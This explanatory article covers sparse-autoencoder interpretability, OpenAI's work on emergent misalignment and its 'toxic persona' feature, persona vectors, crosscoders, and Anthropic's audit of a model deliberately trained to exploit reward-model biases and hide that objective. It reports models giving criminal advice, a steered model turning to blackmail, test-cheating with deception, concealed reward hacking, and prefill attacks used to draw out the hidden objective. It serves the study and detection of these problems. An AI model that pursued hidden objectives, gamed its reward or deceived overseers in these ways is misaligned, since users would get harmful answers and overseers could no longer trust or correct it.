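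The ratings also measure only how often the concept is present when the feature is active, not how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found the latter hard to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this problem by using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their own posts. Suppose 100 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature flags 80 of them along with 20 other posts. Its precision is 80 out of 100 flagged posts, and its recall is 80 out of 100 tagged posts. The F1 score combines the two into one number, here 0.8. Jørgensen and Hansen match features to tags using a version of this score adjusted for how common each tag is.

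Even an accurate description of when a feature is active may not reveal what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a related kind of dictionary that spans several layers. Both were active when someone asked the model for the colour of grass, and both directly promoted words for green. The passages that activated them most strongly were also similar, and were about green. Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

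The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features, only one of which would steer the model on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5. With only the top passages, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. When it could also see which words each feature promoted and which later features it fed into, the score improved to 0.355. The test is small and deliberately hard, but telling similar features apart matters in practice. In the same work, Anthropic tested several features labelled as desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, and only one of them led the model to blackmail when used for steering.

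In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the model's weights instead of example passages to calculate which words a feature makes more likely. A feature passes their test if its top words are similar in spelling and meaning and it strongly favours a few of them. About a quarter of the SAE features in Gemma 2 pass, averaged over the layers. The share depends on Liu and Deng's thresholds, and a feature that fails may still have a meaning that no small group of words expresses. The test does identify features with a real effect, since removing a feature that passed changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features that failed.

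### Splitting, absorption and missing concepts

The features an SAE learns depend heavily on the size of its dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this *splitting*. It often yields useful detail, but it means that the number of features for a concept depends partly on the dictionary size the developer chooses. Someone who monitors only one of the eleven features would miss most mentions of the city.

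*Absorption* is harder to notice. In the example above, suppose A = (1, 0) stands for "this word starts with s" and B = (0, 1) for the meaning of the word "short". Every occurrence of "short" has both properties and produces the activation (3, 4). The SAE reduces the penalty by learning the combined entry C for this word, which leaves A inactive on "short" even though the word starts with s. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) reports this case in an SAE for a Gemma model. In the feature's top passages, it activates only on words that start with s, so the label looks right. Finding the exceptions requires checking the words on which the feature is inactive.

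Large dictionaries can also waste much of their capacity on *dead* features, which Templeton and colleagues define as entries that were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Entries still in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The "34 million features" are thus closer to 12 million. Some of the remaining entries may represent concepts too rare to appear in the sample, but most seem to be dead because of the training method. A few weeks after Anthropic's paper, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a top-k SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million entries, of which only 7 percent were dead.

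Retraining can change the dictionary even when its size stays the same. In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random starting values. Two dictionaries with 131,000 entries each shared only about 30 percent of their features. A dictionary is therefore one possible way to divide up the activations, and an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in one might find something in another.

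Finally, a dictionary may have no entry for a concept that the model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. This happens because an entry that is active once in a hundred million tokens hardly reduces the average error in the training loss, so training uses the dictionary's capacity for common concepts first. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because a dangerous intention might show up in very few of the texts on which developers train an SAE. The parts of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild also affect the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the versions rebuilt by their SAE, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

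### The dispute over usefulness

By 2025 researchers had begun to compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. In March of that year, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. A probe limited to one SAE feature failed to fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on conversations closed only about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the ordinary probe.

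The team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had apparently discarded information the task required. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

This result undermines the argument that SAE features should hold up better on new data because they are closer to the model's own concepts. But the comparison favoured the probe in one respect, because the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples, so they didn't need a method that works without labels. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that methods trained on labels often outperform dictionaries.

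SAEs have also been disappointing for steering. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into gibberish. SAEs did worse than several simple baselines, and asking the model to include the concept worked best.

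Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels were largely to blame. They matched features to Stack Exchange tags using the F1 score, kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several forums, the SAE then did about as well as the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. Features selected by the new procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so the improvement does not come only from steering strengths or easier concepts.

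Prompting still did better overall. Because the best matches were selected, the paper shows what good SAE features can do, but not that a developer could find one for any concept they need. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage to the model, and recommend it more for research than for products.

Developers still use SAEs. Qwen-Scope, released in 2026, offers SAE features for Alibaba's Qwen models as development tools. OpenAI has used an SAE to compare a model before and after training, and a team of auditors used one to find an objective that Anthropic had deliberately hidden in a model. Neither group had labelled examples of what it was looking for, which is the situation where SAEs have their clearest advantage over probes.

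### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers built dictionaries mainly because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Several studies from 2026 question this. If they are right, researchers could interpret the model's neurons directly, without having to train an SAE or deal with its errors and missing concepts.

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that lets Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, as in "the parent is" and "the parents are". They kept a set of neurons, replaced all the others with their average activations, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. If the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.8 with only the chosen set intact, the *faithfulness* of the set is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the chosen set, which should destroy the preference.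 About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, as did a similar number of SAE features.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they mistakenly treated the entries of the MLP block's output vector as the neurons. An MLP block first computes its neurons' activations, applying a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into the output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Using the activations from before the mixing step made the sets of neurons about a hundred times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap. However, these findings only show how few neurons a simple grammatical task requires, and a person may not be able to understand a set of neurons just because it is small.

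Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broader claim in October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons have an understandable job and that the field misread its evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

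On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things first responded to one concept and then to neighbouring ones as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also now thinks the image-model neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, long the standard example of polysemanticity, detects a V shape common to both.

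The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. An inventive enough reader can link almost any two concepts, so a plausible story about a neuron is weak evidence unless it also predicts something. Chris Potts of Stanford University, quoted in the same news report, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

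*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, provided the kind of test that the essay lacked. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, called *experts*. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although comparing against random text makes this task fairly easy. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description. This achieved 73 percent of the best possible repair of the damage from removing the neuron, though only for strong activations.

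The finding that few neurons matter on each token may not be general. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep if their loss may rise by the same 2.9 percent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in the Qwen model. Because larger models have so many more neurons, the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. The absolute number matters more than the share to someone who wants to follow a model's reasoning neuron by neuron.

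SAEs would still be useful even if neurons were readable. Neurons are inside the MLP blocks, but Anthropic trained its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, whose individual entries have no special meaning. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A researcher may be able to read one neuron's contribution without a dictionary, but would still need a way to separate the contributions after the model adds them together.

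## Comparing a model before and after training: OpenAI's misaligned persona features

A developer who has versions of a model from before and after a round of training can narrow the search for a flaw to the features that changed. Researchers call this *model diffing*. OpenAI used it in 2025 to look for the cause of a strange side effect of training.

### Emergent misalignment

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often for a specific job. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice in eight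 subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. OpenAI's companion article, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example in which a user asks for quick ways to make money. The original GPT-4o suggests freelancing and selling valuables, while a version trained on wrong advice about cars suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

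Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Misalignment also appeared when the team trained another model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning and gave high scores to wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something the model had already learned. One hint was that the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

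### Ranking the features, then steering with them

The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that has been through pretraining only. They then ran the original GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature they computed

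Δ_i = (average strength f_i after fine-tuning) − (average strength f_i before).

They averaged this change over nine misaligned versions, ranked the features by it and kept the top 1,000.

A large change in a feature does not show that it causes the bad behaviour, because fine-tuning also changes other things, such as style and subject matter. In the second step, the team therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They then took the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers and tried 15 strengths for each. Because steering too strongly can make any model incoherent, they used the highest strength at which at most 10 percent of the answers were incoherent. A language model graded the answers and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical ones as misaligned. The team kept the ten features with the strongest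 effect for the final list.

The two steps ordered the features very differently. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment ranked only tenth by change, and none of the nine above it made the final list. One feature on that list had ranked 573rd.

### The toxic persona

Feature 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi fighter pilot boasting about an attack on a crowd and a scheming character in fan fiction. In chats it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. It distinguished these role-play jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

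Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions reduced their misalignment, almost completely in the version trained on insecure code but only partly in the one trained on bad legal advice. The feature therefore contributes to misalignment but does not fully explain it. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate about facts, whereas adding a feature for satire increased factual errors. OpenAI notes that steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

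Wang and colleagues propose that training on wrong advice about cars strengthens a feature for villains because GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of whom would plausibly give bad advice. Strengthening such a character makes the wrong answers in the training data more probable, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely. To test part of this explanation, they steered the original model with the toxic persona feature, without any fine-tuning, and measured its loss on the training data. The loss fell on every wrong-advice dataset and rose on almost all the correct ones. Training could therefore reduce its loss by strengthening this feature, although the test does not prove that this is how fine-tuning changed the model.

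*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which fine-tuning only adds a fixed vector b = αv to the residual stream, where v is the persona's direction. This would be identical to steering with strength α. Real fine-tuning can also change the model in other ways, which may be why subtracting one direction did not fix every version of the model.

### An early warning and a quick repair

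The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned versions of the model from the normal ones across the subject areas Wang and colleagues tested. For the strongest features, activations on a single prompt were enough to separate them. The team had picked the features using many of the same models, which makes these results less impressive.

Two further experiments are better evidence that the feature could serve as a warning. In the first, the team mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5 percent of the examples were incorrect, although none of the model's answers to the 44 prompts counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of incorrect examples reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. In the second, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o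 on examples of cheating on programming tests. Again, none of the model's answers to the 44 prompts counted as misaligned, but the feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive. For example, it confidently answered questions that required tools it did not have.

Monitoring only the toxic persona feature would miss some models that give answers graded as misaligned. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code and answers written by people, some versions gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, but the feature was not very active. These models were also incoherent, and even harmless human data had this effect, so the team thinks it is a different phenomenon.

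A small amount of further training nearly eliminated the misaligned answers. The team fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps with four examples each, and the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to the original level. A developer who checked only the misalignment score could have missed these remaining problems.

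Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, because they already knew the bad behaviour and had prompts that elicited it. They also repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features came between 45th and 73rd, so someone reading the labels of the top 100 could have found them. But two of the ten features fell out of the top 1,000, and the steering step still required a known behaviour to measure.

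### Other models and the features that weakened

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared models trained on bad answers with models trained on good answers in the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would largely cancel out. From the features that changed most, they chose 126 with suspicious labels, and 25 of these caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with the strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 27B for "evil" or "uncensored" jailbreak personas, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent when that model was fine-tuned on bad answers.

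Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with random features from the same lists. Even at their most effective strength, these features produced misaligned answers only 0.06 to 0.20 percent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the selected ones. But the size of a feature's change did not predict the strength of its effect. In this study, the ranking helped produce a pool of candidates, and the researchers relied heavily on the labels to choose among them.

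They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the team turned them into question-and-answer pairs. Fine-tuning on pairs that a language model wrote on the same themes did produce it, at rates of up to 10.8 percent. This fits OpenAI's experience with human data. A document that strongly activates a harmful feature is therefore not necessarily dangerous to train on.

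Searching only for features that become more active after training can miss features that help correct misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, Tom Dupre la Tour examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The feature that weakened most is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Steering with this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model while keeping the answers coherent. But subtracting many of the most corrective features from the original GPT-4o did little to make it misaligned. These features seem to protect against misalignment, while the persona features that became more active drive it.

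### Tracing bad answers to features

Ranking features by how much they change during training can miss the ones that cause a behaviour, and it requires a closely related model without the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addressed both problems by comparing two answers from the same model to the same prompt, one good and one bad.

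For a given answer, *attribution* estimates how much less likely the answer would be if a feature on the prompt had only its average value. Let L = −ln(probability of the answer), so that a higher L means a less likely answer. Testing each feature directly would require a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead compute the gradient g, which shows how L responds to a small change in each entry of the activation h. One gradient calculation then gives an estimate for every feature:

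attribution_i = −(g·d_i) × ((h − h̄)·d_i)

Here d_i is the feature's direction and h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The first factor measures how strongly the feature could make the answer more likely, and the second measures how much further than average the activation extends along the feature's direction. An attribution of 0.6 means that setting the feature to its average would raise L by about 0.6, which multiplies the answer's probability by e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55. This estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the change.

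The method averages attribution over the prompt's tokens for each answer, then subtracts the good answer's average from the bad answer's. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. The table shows three imaginary features on a single token.

| Feature | (h − h̄)·d | g·d, bad answer | g·d, good answer | Attribution, bad | Attribution, good | Difference |
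| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for advice | 6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Outrage | 2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Villains | 0 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second feature explains why the model gave the bad answer instead of the good one. The first is very active but supports both answers equally. The third could strongly promote the bad answer, but it did not cause that answer here because it is no more active than usual on this prompt.

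Because a single pair of answers gives noisy results, Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged over 35 pairs from a model trained on inaccurate health information. They also used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they steered with the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by change in activation. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or decrease the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. They needed a second, well-behaved model only for this comparison and some of the steering tests.

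The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language, so the researchers named it "provocative". It also had the strongest effect of any feature on either list, increasing misaligned answers by 53 percent in one case and undesirable validation by 40 percent in the other. Malice and excessive agreement thus share a cause in the model, which few people would have guessed. However, attribution requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it can help explain only flaws that are already known.

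### Persona vectors: checking the data before training

Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar idea to predict how training data would change a model's character. Their method starts from a trait that the developer names in advance. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains, an automated procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It prompts the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtracts the average activations:

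v = average(h when showing the trait) − average(h when suppressing it)

The result is a *persona vector*. Chen and colleagues computed such vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the making up of facts.

To check a training example with prompt x and answer y, the developer also has the untrained model write its own answer y′. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for the resulting score, the *projection difference*:

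score = v · [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)]

If the training answer has a reading of 2.6 along the "evil" vector and the model's own answer has one of 1.0, the score is 1.6, and training on this example should push the model towards the trait. If the prompt asks for a villain's monologue, both answers might have a reading of 2.6. The score is then zero, because the model already writes such a monologue when asked.

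Kowal and colleagues tested how well this score finds bad data. They built four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how evil its answers were. On opinions and medical advice, the score worked better than *influence functions*, a much slower method that estimates how each training example changes a model. On mathematical mistakes, it was less reliable than influence functions, and a simpler score that leaves out the model's own answer sometimes failed completely. This weakness is serious because emergent misalignment is most worrying when the training data does not look evil. A wrong calculation may contain little for an "evil" vector to detect, even if training on many of them changes the model's character.

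The simpler score did well on real conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that ranked safest by the simpler score gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are low, so the practical benefit is hard to judge. Speed is a clearer advantage. Processing 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simpler score and 142 seconds with the projection difference, compared with 1,161 seconds with influence functions.

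### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

Wang and colleagues used a dictionary made for the base model, which may have no entry for a concept that first appears during later training. A *crosscoder*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary from both models at once. Each entry has a single strength f_i on a given text but a separate direction in each model:

ĥ_base = b_base + Σ f_i d_i,base and ĥ_chat = b_chat + Σ f_i d_i,chat

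An entry whose direction has length zero in the base model contributes nothing there, so it seems to be unique to the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this conclusion is often wrong. The original crosscoder's loss includes a penalty equal to the entry's strength, f_i, times the sum of its direction's lengths in the two models. Suppose the strength is 1, the penalty has a weight of 1, and the feature contributes a vector of length 0.4 to the base model's activation. If the learned base-model direction has length x, its part of the loss is (0.4 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 0. The crosscoder therefore leaves the feature out of its description of the base model, even though the feature is weakly present there.

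The crosscoder can also mistakenly list a single concept twice, once as unique to the base model and once as unique to the chat model, even when the feature is strong. One shared entry with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 at strength 1. Two separate entries, one for each model, have the same total penalty, so the training loss does not favor the shared entry.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model were not. They fixed much of the problem by limiting the number of active entries instead of penalising lengths, because two entries then count twice as much toward the limit as one. The remaining chat features included several for refusing requests and one for false statements by the user. When they added the more chat-specific half of the top features to the base model's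 activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result, the gap to the chat model's own predictions shrank by 50 percent over the first nine tokens measured. Adding the other half shrank it by 6 percent.

Some false differences may remain. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They also describe a method by Kempf and colleagues in which a language model compares two models' answers and summarises the differences. This method matched an SAE-based one on many measures and needs no access to activations, but it can find only differences that appear in the answers. The models trained on 5 percent bad data gave no misaligned answers to OpenAI's 44 prompts, so the method would have found none, even though the toxic persona feature had already become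 more active.

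## The auditing game: finding an objective that was deliberately hidden

Unlike OpenAI's researchers, someone who audits a new model before release usually does not know which behaviour to look for. If the audit finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model is sound or the audit was weak. One way to test an audit is to give a model a known flaw and see whether people who know nothing about it can find it. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported such a test at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

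### Training a model to please its grader

Developers train many chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot that has learned about these mistakes might start to exploit them, even when this makes its answers worse for users. Marks and colleagues call the objective of exploiting these mistakes *reward-model sycophancy*. They use "objective" to mean only that a model behaves as if it is pursuing something in many settings, including ones absent from its training.

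The team invented 52 biases for imaginary reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then used a language model to write documents that presented the biases as established facts, including a food blogger's post about AI recipes and abstracts citing a nonexistent Oxford study. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on these documents.

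Next it trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example answers and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually had those 47. It kept the other five out of this stage. According to the documents, one of the 47 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in this kind of training might affect a model's behaviour, so a model that pursues high scores has a reason to hide that it does. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to expose the objective.

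### One objective or 47 habits?

A model that puts chocolate in recipes may have learned only that specific habit. Marks and colleagues therefore measured how often the model exploited the five held-out biases, as a share of the answers where it could have. For example, if 10 of 40 answers with recipes include chocolate, the rate for the chocolate bias is 25 percent. The rate for the held-out biases hardly changed when the model trained on the documents. It rose substantially during the later training, even though no example in that training rewarded the held-out biases.

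In another test, the researchers put several news articles in the prompt and asked about one of them. A different article reported a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for code blocks. The researchers compared articles that attributed these biases to reward models with articles that attributed them to other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers, because a merely suggestible model would follow the bias in either case. The difference in the model's responses was near zero at first and grew during the later training. Versions of the model that weren't trained on the invented documents were also much less sycophantic. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about getting high scores from reward models, though all of it comes from the model's behaviour.

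### The blind game

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. They first did an open-ended search for concerning behaviour. Then they had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the held-out biases. To win, a team had to attribute this habit to the biases of reward models and identify more than 90 percent of the 52 biases.

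Teams 1 to 3 received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The invented documents made up 0.01 percent of the pretraining sample, or about 450 of 4.5 million text sequences. Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts and read replies. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had information about the invented biases. Elapsed hours are those when at least one member was working.

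| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Strange replies, then SAE features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Strange replies, then a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | None | over 14 | over 70 |

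Anthropic had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but one of its members, a researcher in New York, finished before most of the California-based auditors had woken up. That researcher became Team 1, and the remaining members became Team 2. The researcher ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the SAE features active on the full stop at the end. After going through almost 200 features, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on the invented documents in the training data. The search would have been shorter on the word "behaviors", where the feature ranked much higher.

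Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, then examined features with similar directions. One of these led the team to training examples in which Anthropic had accidentally left the tags of a hidden scratchpad. The team used the tags to draw out more habits, put the habits it had found into a single prompt, and looked at which features were active. The eighth most active feature led the team to the documents.

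Team 3 used a *prefill attack*, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The team's opening imitated a private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Hundreds of continuations contained repeated references to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents through a fictional name that the document-writing model had overused. Marks and colleagues regard that shortcut as an artefact of the setup, but think the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

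Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the biases. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but it could not rule out simpler explanations, such as direct training on each odd habit. Examining the training data would have ruled out many of these explanations. The task was possible in principle, because the model described the Oxford study and all 52 biases when asked about the study by name.

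Team 3 had the weights but never looked at activations, so its advantage over Team 4 was the training data, and perhaps that its members worked at Anthropic. It also needed fewer researcher-hours than Team 2, which had SAEs. Four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the methods, but the game is better evidence for the value of training data than of internal features.

### Eight techniques compared

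After the game, Marks and colleagues tried eight techniques, this time knowing the answer.

| Technique | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Keyword search of the training data | Worked for terms such as "AI model", but usually failed for pairs of words describing a bias |
| Semantic search of the training data | Often worked for descriptions of a bias, usually failed for examples of the behaviour |
| Prefill attack | 11% of replies to one prompt mentioned reward models or the training method |
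| Having the model write as someone other than the assistant | Revealed the biases in 1.2% of simulated conversations and 11.4% of plain-text continuations |
| SAE features active on a prompt | Found bias features on many prompts |
| SAE features that affect a surprising word | Found bias features, but only with unusual settings |
| SAE features active where the assistant's reply begins | 2 of 83 features concerned the biases |
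| Adding random noise to activations | Revealed the objective in under 1% of replies |

Semantic search uses a small separate model to turn texts into vectors and finds the documents closest to a query. Changing the speaker works because the secrecy training covered only the assistant's replies. The same network can also write the user's next message or continue an ordinary text about "the assistant", and it revealed more when it did so. The rates at which it revealed the biases may be unrealistically high. Even with an empty prompt, the model mentioned the biases in 2.4 percent of samples, probably because it had trained on a concentrated set of documents about them.

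The steering results complicate any causal explanation. The researchers changed each feature's strength and measured the effect on the probability of a surprising word, such as "chocolate" in a lasagne recipe. Features for the biases had large effects, but strengthening them sometimes made the sycophantic answer less likely. The team could find the right features only by ignoring the sign of the effect and steering strongly.

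### Was the SAE more than a search tool?

Team 1 may have succeeded without the SAE revealing anything that the model was concealing. When Marks and colleagues used the researcher's sentence as a query for semantic search, the 20th closest document was one of the invented ones. The search found it without using the audited model. The SAE feature may simply have responded to text about AI behaviour, which both the sentence and the documents contain.

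Other findings are harder to explain this way. In one example, a user asks what wedding rings are made of, and the model adds gold's atomic number in brackets. A bias feature ranked 18th among a million by total activity over the conversation, even though nothing in it concerns AI. Bias features were also active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply in more than 90 percent of ordinary chats. Semantic search cannot find anything from such a marker. The SAE does seem to have picked up a connection the model made between its odd habits and the documents. But the researchers thought to examine the marker only after seeing a bias feature there, so a blind auditor might not have tried it.

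This connection was much easier to see because the SAEs in the game were trained on data that included the invented documents. When Team 1 opened the right feature, its top passages included evidence from those documents. An auditor using an SAE trained without them might not find the feature, or might have to guess its meaning from unrelated passages.

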